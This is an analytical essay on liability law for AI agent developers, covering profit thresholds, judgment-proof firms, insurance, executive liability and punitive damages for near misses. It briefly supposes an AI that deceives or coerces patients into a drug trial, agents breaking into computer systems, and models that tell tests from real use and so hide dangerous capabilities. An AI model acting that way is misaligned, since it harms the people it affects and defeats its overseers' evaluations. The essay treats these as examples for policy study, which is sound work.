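These accounts allow a rough estimate of how much liability would make a company like Anthropic give up agents. The company would lose the revenue that depends on autonomy, but it could save some of what it spends on serving those customers. Computing is the largest potential saving. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. If it could cut that spending in proportion to the lost sales, each lost dollar of revenue would reduce its profit by about 42 cents.

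Anthropic probably could not cut its computing costs that much at first. Franzen notes that its infrastructure contracts can require payments for years, even for capacity it does not use. If computing costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose nearly the whole dollar.

But some customers would buy a tool instead. In the example, the tool earns $12 billion and the agent earns $30 billion, so the tool recovers 40% of the agent's profit. The table applies these assumptions to revenue of $68 billion a year. Each figure is the yearly liability for autonomy above which the company would do better without agents.

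| Share of revenue that depends on autonomy | Computing costs stay the same | Computing costs fall in proportion | Computing costs fall, and a tool recovers 40% of the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $14 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| 50% | $34 billion | $14 billion | $9 billion |
| 80% | $54 billion | $23 billion | $14 billion |

The estimates leave out any savings on staff and marketing, so they are somewhat too high. The range is wide, but the $18 billion in the example falls well inside it. In the middle case, where half of revenue depends on autonomy and computing costs fall in proportion, the threshold is $14 billion, about a fifth of revenue.

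The threshold at which liability would make a company give up agents can be higher than its entire profit. In the middle case, $12 billion of liability would turn Anthropic's yearly profit of $10 billion into a loss of $2 billion. If Anthropic gave up agents to avoid the liability, it would lose $14 billion of profit and end up with a loss of $4 billion. It would therefore keep the agents despite the loss, at least until it could cut its other costs or build a good enough tool.

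Current profits also understate how much AI firms could lose by giving up agents. Dina cites a report that Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Annual profits would eventually have to reach about $75 billion for investors to earn even 5% a year on the lower figure. If half of that profit depended on autonomy, executives planning for the long term would give up agents only if they expected liability of around $38 billion a year.

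Past payments are far below all of these numbers. Reaching $14 billion would take 58 verdicts the size of Tesla's every year. If instead each intrusion by an agent led to $5 million in damages, the company would have to pay for about 2,800 intrusions a year.

### Why past payments may understate future ones

Supporters of graded liability can reply that it is too early to judge. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, so even the most successful agents have been on sale for less than two years. Court cases take years, and most of the growth in use has happened within the past year. Some of the harm agents have already done may not have led to a claim yet.

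This is a good argument about small, frequent harms. If agents break into more systems as more people use them, claims should start to appear, and insurers and executives can count them. But revenue also grows with use. For these harms to drive companies away from agents, the damages from each hour of an agent's work would have to rise relative to what the customer pays for that hour. Safer models would lower that ratio, while more capable agents with access to bank accounts and industrial equipment could raise it.

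When disasters are rare, a clean record gives almost no information about the risk. At the example's yearly risk of 1%, there is a 98% chance that nothing happens in the first two years. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1% and zero were equally likely would, after two years without a disaster, still put the chance that the risk was 1% at 49.5%. A record of no payments is therefore compatible with an expected liability of $50 billion a year.

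The record is also consistent with an expected liability of zero. Two executives can therefore reasonably disagree about whether agents are the company's best product or a ruinous one, and the one who wants to sell agents has no bad experience to explain away.

If the small claims stay small, graded liability has to work mainly through the threat of a disaster. A harm with a 1% chance of happening each year would create $14 billion a year in expected liability only if it cost $1.4 trillion and the company expected to pay all of it. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, about a tenth of the $1.4 trillion.

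## Harms larger than the firm can pay

A company that owes $1.4 trillion and can raise $147 billion will pay at most $147 billion and then go bankrupt. Its owners lose their whole stake, and the victims are not compensated for the rest. The owners would lose no more if the harm were ten times as large, so they have no financial reason to care how far the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can do more harm than it can pay for, even if it is very rich.

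Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build the nuclear plant even when a coal plant would be better for society. It may then also spend too little on running the nuclear plant safely.

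### Spending on safety

If x is again spending on care and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm H, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)H. Under strict liability, a firm whose assets A are less than H minimizes x + p(x)A instead.

In this example, a firm that spends x billion dollars on care has a yearly risk of p(x) = 0.01e^(−x) of causing $1,000 billion in harm. The risk is 1% with no spending on care, and each extra billion dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The firm has $200 billion in assets.

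- The efficient level of care minimizes x + 10e^(−x), which gives x = ln 10, or about 2.3. The remaining risk is 0.1%.
- The firm minimizes x + 2e^(−x), which gives x = ln 2, or about 0.69. The remaining risk is 0.5%.

The firm saves $1.6 billion a year on safety, and the expected harm to outsiders rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. A firm with less than $100 billion would spend nothing on safety, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

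### Negligence with limited assets

Shavell's paper also shows that when firms cannot pay for all the harm they might do, negligence can make them more careful than strict liability does. This less familiar result complicates the case for graded liability. The table continues the example and assumes that courts set the standard of due care at the efficient level of $2.3 billion.

| Firm's assets | Care and remaining risk under strict liability | Care and remaining risk under negligence |
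|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | none, 1% | none, 1% |
| $200 billion | $0.69 billion, 0.5% | $0.69 billion, 0.5% |
| $400 billion | $1.39 billion, 0.25% | $2.3 billion, 0.1% |
| $1,000 billion | $2.3 billion, 0.1% | $2.3 billion, 0.1% |

The firm with $400 billion would take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Raising its care from $1.39 billion to $2.3 billion would cost it about $0.92 billion. Under strict liability, the extra care would reduce its expected payments by only $0.6 billion, from $1 billion to $0.4 billion, so the firm would not take it. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so the same spending would save the full $1 billion. Any firm with assets above about $368 billion would meet the negligence standard, whereas under strict liability a firm would take too little care until its assets reached $1,000 billion.

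A poorer firm will ignore a standard that is too expensive to meet. For the firm with $200 billion, ignoring the standard costs $1.69 billion a year in care and expected damages, which is cheaper than complying. If the court required only $1.6 billion of care, the firm would comply, and the risk would fall from 0.5% to 0.2%. But courts do not normally lower the standard for poorer defendants.

Strict liability loses much of its power to limit activity once the harm exceeds the firm's assets. This weakens the case for using a strict top tier to get fewer agents as well as more careful developers, even if negligence also does little to limit activity. For the firm with $400 billion, care and liability together cost $2.39 billion a year under strict liability and $2.3 billion under negligence. Moving this firm to the strict tier would therefore cost it only about $84 million a year, which gives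 it little reason to give up a product that earns billions. The move would also raise the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.25%.

That comparison favors negligence because it assumes that a court knows how much an AI developer should spend. Courts often look to industry custom, which may be inadequate. If they accepted $1 billion as reasonable, the same firm would spend that much and leave a risk of 0.37%, which is higher than under strict liability.

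Economists also disagree about how general the result is. Shavell treats care as an effort that doesn't use up the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper with almost the same title, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety, which makes safety slightly cheaper for a firm facing bankruptcy. This discount is tiny for rare disasters. In the worked example, it adds about $1.5 million to the spending of the firm with $200 billion and raises the threshold from $368 billion to about $369 billion.

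Aguirre's scheme does keep one threat that depends on fault, the personal liability of executives for gross negligence. Shavell includes criminal penalties among his remedies because the fear of prison can deter people who have too little money at stake. But avoiding gross negligence requires little care, and an executive could do it while spending much less than $2.3 billion.

### The agent becomes profitable again

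In the running example, the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion harm. Under full liability, that risk costs the firm an expected $50 billion a year, well above the agent's extra profit of $18 billion. But if the firm has only $400 billion to lose, the expected cost falls to $4 billion a year, so the firm builds the agent.

The size of the disaster no longer affects the decision, because the firm would expect to pay the same $4 billion a year whether the harm was $500 billion or $50 trillion. Expected liability would match the extra $18 billion only if the yearly risk rose to 4.5% or, at a risk of 1%, if the firm had $1.8 trillion to lose.

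The firm also has less reason to make the agent safer. If it had to pay for all the harm, the $5 billion safeguards described earlier would save it $45 billion a year in expected damages by cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1%. When it can lose at most $400 billion, they save it only $3.6 billion a year, which is less than they cost, so the firm leaves them out and the risk stays at 1%.

A better definition of an agent would not solve this, because even a well-placed sharp line between agents and safer products stops working when liability falls below 16% of its full value. The asset limit alone reduces liability to 8%, before the firm accounts for delay or for claims that might fail.

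### Which AI firms could pay

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, chose the figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thought the liability was extremely unlikely to bankrupt any of them.

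He was less confident about the startups. Many of them owned little that a court could sell, because their value lay in algorithms, brands and the knowledge of employees who could leave for a competitor. He thought having to pay $20 billion would probably bankrupt most of them, though Anthropic might survive by raising more money. He could not tell whether OpenAI's investors would rescue it or rush to sell their shares. xAI looked safer because it had expensive hardware and Elon Musk's backing.

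Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. At the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks with more cash, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). The November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, though Anthropic receives nothing from shares that existing holders sold. Anthropic could pay $20 billion without borrowing, and its cash could now be around $200 billion, the same as the assets of the poorer firm in the worked example.

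OpenAI's valuation has risen, but the company is still losing money. Trout gave its value as $300 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it is raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, about as much as the $11 billion of new funding that Deutscher (2026) describes in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. OpenAI could probably raise $20 billion if investors still believed in the company after the accident.

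So the leading startups now look much more like the large technology companies in Trout's test. But all of these companies are judgment-proof for a harm of $5 trillion.

Anthropic's cash also overstates what victims could collect. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power in the company's filing, of which it cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. (*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the cash at $131 billion.) If Anthropic went bankrupt, suppliers with unpaid contracts would compete with accident victims for whatever was left. If the company had $200 billion, owed victims $300 billion and faced supplier claims for the full $441 billion, victims would get about $81 billion if everyone received the same fraction of what they were owed. The suppliers' claims would probably be smaller, because they could rent the capacity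 to someone else. But the company also plans to spend much of its cash on these contracts, which would leave less for victims of a later disaster.

On the other hand, the owners could lose more than the firm's cash. Trout objects that the textbook model counts only a firm's present assets and leaves out its future profits, which bankruptcy would also destroy. A company's market value includes investors' estimate of those profits. The table shows how the choice in the running example depends on the amount at stake.

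| What the owners could lose | Expected liability at a 1% yearly risk | Yearly risk at which the firm would switch to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | 90% |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | 9% |
| $400 billion | $4 billion | 4.5% |
| $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | 1.2% |
| $3 trillion | $30 billion | 0.6% |
| $5 trillion or more | $50 billion | 0.36% |

If Anthropic's whole market value counts as money it could lose, liability comes close to outweighing the agent's extra profit. But a $5 trillion disaster would wipe out much of that value under any liability rule, because customers would leave and governments might shut the product down. The owners already run that risk, and they sell agents anyway. A new liability rule adds to their possible loss only the value that would otherwise have survived the disaster.

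Trout concludes that the race for market share, the neglect of safety research and the overconfidence of founders distort the AI industry more than firms' limited assets do. This surprised him, because his earlier work had treated limited assets as the main distortion. He guesses that Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident.

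Trout's guess is plausible, but $80 billion is small next to the harms that graded liability is supposed to prevent. At a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss is $0.8 billion a year, so even a perfectly rational executive would keep the agent. The more relevant comparison is with an executive who stands to lose $5 trillion, which is more than any company can pay. Trout may still be right that other distortions matter more, because an executive who ignores small probabilities would ignore this one however much was at stake.

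The table also suggests that heavy liability would affect companies unevenly. A technology company worth $3 trillion might give up the agent while a rival worth $400 billion kept it. Customers who wanted agents would then buy them from the rival, which has less to lose and so less reason to be careful.

### Oil wells and hazardous work

The best evidence that bankruptcy protection makes firms careless comes from Texas. In 2001 the state passed a law requiring oil and gas companies to buy bonds, which insure against environmental damage the companies might not pay for. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to compare companies' behavior before and after they lost bankruptcy protection. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare companies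 that already had bonds with similar companies that did not need them yet.

According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. Oil and gas output fell by about 5% on average among the smallest 80% of firms, each of which took in less than about $1.05 million a year.

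The environmental improvements were much larger than the fall in output:

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells (abandoned by a company that left the industry), per lease | −65% for all firms, −76% for the smallest 80% |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | about −24% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | −69%, or −51% when compared with Louisiana |

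The results for violations and blowouts are less certain than those for exit and output because they come from comparing the years before and after the law passed, and something else might have changed in those years. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared blowouts with those in Louisiana, which had no such law. Differences between firms also suggest that the law reduced violations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, as the theory predicts if only the small ones had been counting on bankruptcy.

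Boomhower found that most of the small firms' production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, and that some high-cost production stopped. Making firms face the full cost of their accidents mostly changed who drilled and how carefully. If the same happened in AI, the richest companies would end up with the agents. That would improve safety but fall far short of the switch to tools that Aguirre predicts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can undesirably keep out poorer firms.

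Without any such requirement, heavier liability can instead push dangerous work toward small companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company that expects big claims decades later has a strong incentive to stop doing the hazardous task itself and buy the result from a small, separate company. By the time workers fall ill, the small company may have closed or have no money left to pay them.

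To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins examined how many small corporations entered different sectors of the American economy as liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They linked the changes to substantial shifts in entry in the risky sectors. This evidence is indirect, since companies also hire small suppliers for lower prices or specialized skills. But a general trend toward outsourcing would not by itself explain why entry depended on how hazardous the sector was.

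*Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), from the Ford School of Public Policy, describes a working paper that found a similar shift in oil and gas wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania. Large companies tend to transfer wells that no longer produce much to companies with fewer wells and lower profits, and these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. The transfers may also save money, so avoiding liability need not be the only motive.

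### Subsidiaries and spin-offs

An AI company could try the same thing by putting its agents in a subsidiary. Under limited liability, shareholders, including parent companies, normally lose only what they have invested. If a company worth $3 trillion moves its agent business into a subsidiary with $50 billion in assets, its expected liability falls from $30 billion a year to $0.5 billion, and the agent is profitable again. The subsidiary can keep its assets low by paying its profits to the parent every year.

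Courts can hold the parent responsible by "piercing the corporate veil", but they do so sparingly. Aguirre's rule would be harder to evade because its joint and several liability reaches creators and hosts. A parent that trained the model or ran it in its own data centers would have to pay out of its own assets. To avoid liability, the parent would have to let the subsidiary develop its own models and rent computing power elsewhere, and the outside host would then be liable too.

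Adding defendants increases the money available to victims, but each company still considers only its own possible loss. If the developer has $400 billion at stake and the host has $600 billion, their combined expected liability is $10 billion a year. Even if the host passed its $6 billion share on to the developer through higher prices, the agent would still be worth building. Mandatory insurance or a fund that pooled the liability of several developers might further increase the amount at stake, but larger punitive damages would not, because a bankrupt company cannot pay those either.

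It is harder to hold the parent liable after a complete spin-off, in which it gives or sells the agent business to new owners. A model and the people who understand it can move to a new company much more easily than an oil field can. The parent might remain liable for models it had already created, but not for ones that the new company trained from scratch.

A large company can get much the same protection by investing in a startup instead of building agents itself. If the startup causes a disaster, the investor loses only its investment. In its filing, Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily strategic business partners. Shavell expects liability for such third parties to reduce risk only if they have their own assets at stake and can control the injurer's conduct. Under Aguirre's rule, a partner that also hosted the startup's models would be liable as a host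 and could refuse to run them. A partner that supplied only money would not be liable, and without a vote it would have little say over whether the startup built an agent or a tool.

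## Why firms give rare catastrophes too little weight

A company that could pay for a disaster in full may still give the expected cost too little weight when it plans. The factor w in the formula for expected liability measures that weight. At w = 0.5, the firm counts the agent's expected liability of $50 billion a year as only $25 billion. Some reasons for a low w are errors of judgment, while others involve no error because the decision-makers expect someone else to bear the loss. Most of these reasons appear in Trout's catalog of distortions that keep firms from taking enough care.

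### Disasters that nobody has seen

Trout draws on work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggesting that people either round a tiny chance down to zero or give it far too much weight. People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, so they tend to underestimate dangers that have left no vivid memories.

Insurance purchases give some evidence that people give rare catastrophes too little weight. Someone who wanted protection from ruin would insure a house against flooding before insuring a bicycle against theft, since most homeowners can afford a new bicycle. *Behavioral bias and the demand for bicycle and flood insurance* (Browne, Knoller and Richter, 2015) found that when one insurer's customers could add either kind of cover to their home insurance, many more bought the bicycle cover. Some may live where floods are no threat, but the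 evidence that customers adjusted their cover when their exposure changed was mixed.

*Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring w. A government reform raised premiums for American homeowners whose federal flood insurance was heavily subsidized, and the study used more than two million yearly policy records to compare these owners with other policyholders. About a quarter of the owners facing the increase canceled, although the insurance still cost less than the average claims it would pay. Someone who refuses to pay 70 cents for a dollar of expected claims is acting as if w were below 0.7. Some owners may have been short of cash or counting on disaster relief, but cancellations also rose and fell with negative news coverage of the reform, which did not affect anyone's flood risk.

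Trout cites research that finds the same biases among managers as among households, though older firms in industries that have already seen a catastrophe tend to do better. AI companies have little such experience. But *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2009) found that American companies were less sensitive to price when buying terrorism insurance than when buying ordinary property insurance, the opposite of what you would expect if they were ignoring catastrophes. Larger companies were also more likely to have terrorism cover. Terrorism insurance cost twice as much per dollar of cover in the New York area as elsewhere, yet companies there were only half as sensitive to the price.

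Terrorism was a vivid danger for those companies, especially in New York. Large AI developers might take the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster just as seriously after one had happened somewhere, but graded liability is meant to prevent the first one.

### Managers who leave before the harm

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an executive who runs a company for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies, as saying that managers who hold a post for a few years and answer to investors every quarter have little reason to prioritize preventing very rare accidents.

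Short tenure weakens an executive's incentive to fund safety research, which often costs money now and prevents accidents later. The executive who pays for it reports a lower profit, and a successor gets most of the benefit. Short tenure would do less damage if each year's risk came only from that year's decisions, because the executive would then face the risk in the same year as the profit.

Pay can distort the decision even when the timing is right. Suppose an executive receives a bonus of 0.1% of profit, and the agent in the running example adds $18 million a year to that bonus. A disaster would cost the executive $200 million in lost pay and shares, an expected loss of $2 million a year. A 0.1% share of the full $50 billion in expected harm would be $50 million, so the executive is in effect using a w of 0.04 ($2 million divided by $50 million).

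A company's board could reduce this problem by paying executives in shares they cannot sell for many years. Founders with large holdings already have much more to lose, but they may have a different problem.

### The most optimistic firm

Trout describes technology founders as unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks. He attributes this partly to venture capitalists, who reward companies that pursue very fast growth. He compares AI development to an auction, which is often won by the bidder who most overestimates the prize's value. Similarly, the company that builds the most powerful agents soonest is probably the one that most underestimates their risks.

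In the running example, the true yearly risk is 1%, but a firm facing full liability would build the agent if it thought the risk was below 0.36%. If each firm had a one-in-five chance of making an error that large, a single firm would probably build the tool. But among ten firms that judged the risk independently, there would be an 89% chance that at least one built the agent, even if their average estimate were exactly right. This would happen even if the firms didn't care about beating each other, and rivalry gives them a further motive to build the agent.

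A few years without a disaster cannot correct a firm's underestimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe, and testing may not correct it either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities.

### Rescue by the government

A firm may also discount a disaster because it expects the government to help. Trout thinks this requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry the government considers too important to lose. He thinks AI meets the first condition, at least until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about, and is increasingly likely to meet the second. Besides a bailout, the government could pay for the emergency response, compensate victims itself, or give the company contracts or cheap loans.

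There is some evidence that such expectations affect behavior. Trout cites research suggesting that the US federal program that backs terrorism insurance encouraged insurers to take more risk than similar programs did in other rich countries. But after a brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he concludes that the companies responsible received quite limited help. A disaster could also turn the public against the industry and make a rescue less likely.

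AI companies and politicians have already argued about rescues, but mostly about rescuing companies that run out of money. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to become AI's "insurer of last resort", though he didn't want it writing the company's insurance policies (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, then suggested a government "backstop" for the company and retracted the remark (Albergotti, *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, 2025). Albergotti argues that no technology company is too big to fail. Altman later wrote, according to PC Gamer, that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers and should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix.

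Whether the government would bail out AI companies is still an open question. In November 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, urged Democrats to rule out a bailout in advance (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby interprets the offer as a way to show investors that the government is on OpenAI's side. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported for OpenAI's latest fundraising, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, and a government that owned it would lose money whenever a court made the company pay damages.

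A rescue weakens deterrence only if it protects the people who made the decision, or the owners they answer to. If the government compensated the victims and then recovered the money from the company, the owners would have as much to lose as before. If it instead used public money to keep the company in business, a 30% chance of such a rescue would cut the owners' expected loss by 30%.

A legislature can also protect companies before anything goes wrong. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes a state bill that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. Developers with a public safety plan would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Under the bill, a careful firm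 would owe nothing for the $5 trillion harm in the example but would still be liable for smaller ones.

### Disasters that leave no one to sue

Liability cannot deter a disaster that would leave no one to bring a case and no court to hear it. Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If a fifth of the 1% risk in the running example came from disasters of this kind, expected liability would fall from $50 billion to $40 billion a year, even though these would be the worst outcomes.

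The executives would die too, so they have a reason for caution apart from the law. But each of them would lose only one life, while the harm would fall on more than eight billion people. An executive who accepted a 0.2% yearly risk of death in return for great wealth or a place in history would be accepting it for everyone else too.

### Why firms might worry enough

Companies sometimes give a danger too much weight. A scandal can drive away customers even if the company pays little in damages, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic warns investors about safety incidents involving other companies' models as well as its own. Juries can also award damages much larger than the harm. In the Tesla case, punitive damages raised the total the company owed to more than five times its share of the compensation.

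These pressures could make AI firms very careful about modest accidents, but they give firms less reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster, because punitive damages add no further deterrent when compensation alone would bankrupt the company.

Ignorance is also unlikely to explain a low w at the leading AI companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. For comparison, the example's risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over a decade. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill also suggests that the company has thought about mass-casualty lawsuits, since it would otherwise have little reason to want protection from them.

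But people can take a danger to the world seriously without expecting to cause it. Trout defines optimists as people who estimate the average risk correctly but believe their own is lower. An optimistic executive could sincerely warn the public about AI while giving too little weight to a disaster caused by the company's own agent. Anthropic's founders write that they started the company largely to help the world "realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers", according to Ortutay, so they presumably think it is safer than its competitors. They may be right, but if every company believes it is safer than average, some must be wrong.

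### The effect of half weight

Nobody has measured w for an AI developer, but modest distortions could easily lower it to about 0.5. If a firm thought its agent was 30% less dangerous than it was, and put the chance of a government rescue at 30%, w would be 0.49.

The table shows the yearly cost the firm would assign to the agent's 1% risk and which product it would choose. The agent's extra profit is still $18 billion.

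| w | Firm able to pay the full $5 trillion | Firm whose owners can lose $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $75 billion, tool | $22.5 billion, tool |
| 1 | $50 billion, tool | $15 billion, agent |
| 0.5 | $25 billion, tool | $7.5 billion, agent |
| 0.25 | $12.5 billion, agent | $3.8 billion, agent |

At w = 0.5, a firm able to pay in full still chooses the tool, but the margin is now small. If it also thought the victims' claim had a 30% chance of failing, the cost would fall to $17.5 billion and it would build the agent. Setting w at 0.5 also doubles the amount owners must have at stake before they prefer the tool, from $1.8 trillion to $3.6 trillion.

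Overreaction could make graded liability more effective. A firm whose owners could lose $1.5 trillion would give up the agent if w were above 1.2, so a firm that moderately overweighted the risk might give up an agent that a perfectly rational firm would keep.

### Personal liability for executives

Aguirre argues that because an AI system cannot be held responsible for harm, the law must hold people and organizations responsible. He proposes making executives and directors personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, which could raise w because they would personally have more to lose. Prosecutors can charge an executive who has already left the company, and a government loan to the company would not cancel the charges.

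Personal liability would do much less to counter optimism. An executive who is sure that nothing will go wrong has no reason to fear the penalty. People who take the danger seriously might also turn down the job and leave it to someone more confident.

Even an executive with an accurate view of the risk might not give up the agent. If the yearly risk of disaster is 1%, and a disaster would lead to a conviction 10% of the time, the chance of conviction is 0.1% a year. The executive in the earlier example gains $16 million a year from the agent after allowing for the expected loss of pay and shares. To outweigh that gain, a conviction would have to be as bad for the executive as losing $16 billion.

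A more serious problem is that personal liability could discourage executives from finding out how dangerous their products are. Cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct often depend on what the defendant knew. An internal study that put the yearly risk at 1% would be strong evidence against an executive who released the agent anyway. If the study raised the chance of conviction after a disaster from 5% to 30%, the executive might prefer not to commission it, especially if acting on the result meant spending $5 billion a year on safeguards. Executives might also stop talking publicly about the risk, because prosecutors could use a statement like Amodei's as evidence.

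Strict liability for the company doesn't have this drawback. The company pays the same damages whether or not it knew about the danger, so Aguirre's scheme would give it good reason to investigate, even though its executives would have a reason not to.

American criminal courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor has to show that the executive suspected the truth and avoided confirming it. A legislature could ease that burden by requiring companies to assess catastrophic risks and treating a failure to do so as gross negligence. It could also protect executives who acted reasonably on what the assessment found, so that personal liability would give executives a reason to investigate risks.

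Aguirre expects his safe harbors to encourage transparency and record-keeping, because most of them require a documented safety case. This requirement gives the maker of a limited system a reason to investigate its risks. A company that builds a full agent without seeking a safe harbor would have no such reason until his licensing rules took effect and required it to submit a safety plan before training.

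## Ways to make firms feel harms they could not pay for

A firm with $400 billion to lose faces only $4 billion a year in expected liability from the agent, against $18 billion of extra profit. To make that firm choose the tool, lawmakers would have to add at least $14 billion a year to the liability gap. Four proposals try to charge firms for harm they could never pay for: extra damages for smaller accidents, compulsory insurance, a fee to the government, and a rule that AI firms cover one another's unpaid damages.

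### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to make a company whose AI causes a smaller accident compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same fault might have caused. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and was lucky to discover the fault in a drug trial rather than in a catastrophe.

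Each plaintiff would receive punitive damages of

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

The table applies the formula to the running example. Suppose the agent also causes $500 million in smaller harms a year, half by breaking into computer systems and half by placing mistaken orders.

| Symbol | Meaning | Victim of a break-in | Victim of a mistaken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | expected harm from disasters too large to compensate | $46 billion | $46 billion |
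| CP | this plaintiff's loss | $5 million | $5 million |
| CT | all the smaller harm the company can expect to pay for | $500 million | $500 million |
| EP | how far precautions against this injury also reduce the risk of disaster | 1 | 0.1 |
| EA | average of EP over all the smaller harm | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| S | punitive damages | $836 million | $84 million |

N is the $50 billion of expected harm minus the $4 billion the firm already expects to pay. In this example, EP is 1 for break-ins because precautions that halved them would also halve the risk of disaster. EP is 0.1 for mistaken orders because precautions that halved them would reduce that risk by only 5%.

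The awards to all the victims add up to N, or $46 billion a year, which is far more than the missing $14 billion. A firm that halved its small accidents without making a disaster less likely would owe each remaining victim twice as much. To save money, it would have to reduce the risk of a disaster. If the $5 billion safeguards described earlier were available, the firm would buy them and keep the agent; otherwise it would switch to the tool.

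The formula would widen the liability gap without a legal definition of autonomy, because a tool that cannot cause the disaster has an N of zero. It also puts a price on disasters that would leave no one to sue. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, the host notes that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would add $80 billion to N. (Weil says courts tend to use somewhat lower values.)

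American law would not allow awards like these today. Courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the constitutional right to due process limits how far they can exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The punitive damages in the example are 92 times the compensation. At nine times, the firm would pay $4.5 billion a year and keep the agent. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

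Somebody also has to estimate N. Weil suggests testing the model for each known route to a catastrophe. Some tests would estimate whether the model could take that route, and others how likely it would be to do so. The total would be a minimum, since testers cannot list every route. Juries would then have to judge what a reasonable developer should have believed before release, with rival experts giving them very different numbers. Weil told AXRP that juries need only be right on average, because a company plans around the award it expects. This works for random errors, but not if most jurors round a small chance of catastrophe down to zero. Trout (2024) worries in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the signal would be so indirect and noisy that companies might think it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety.

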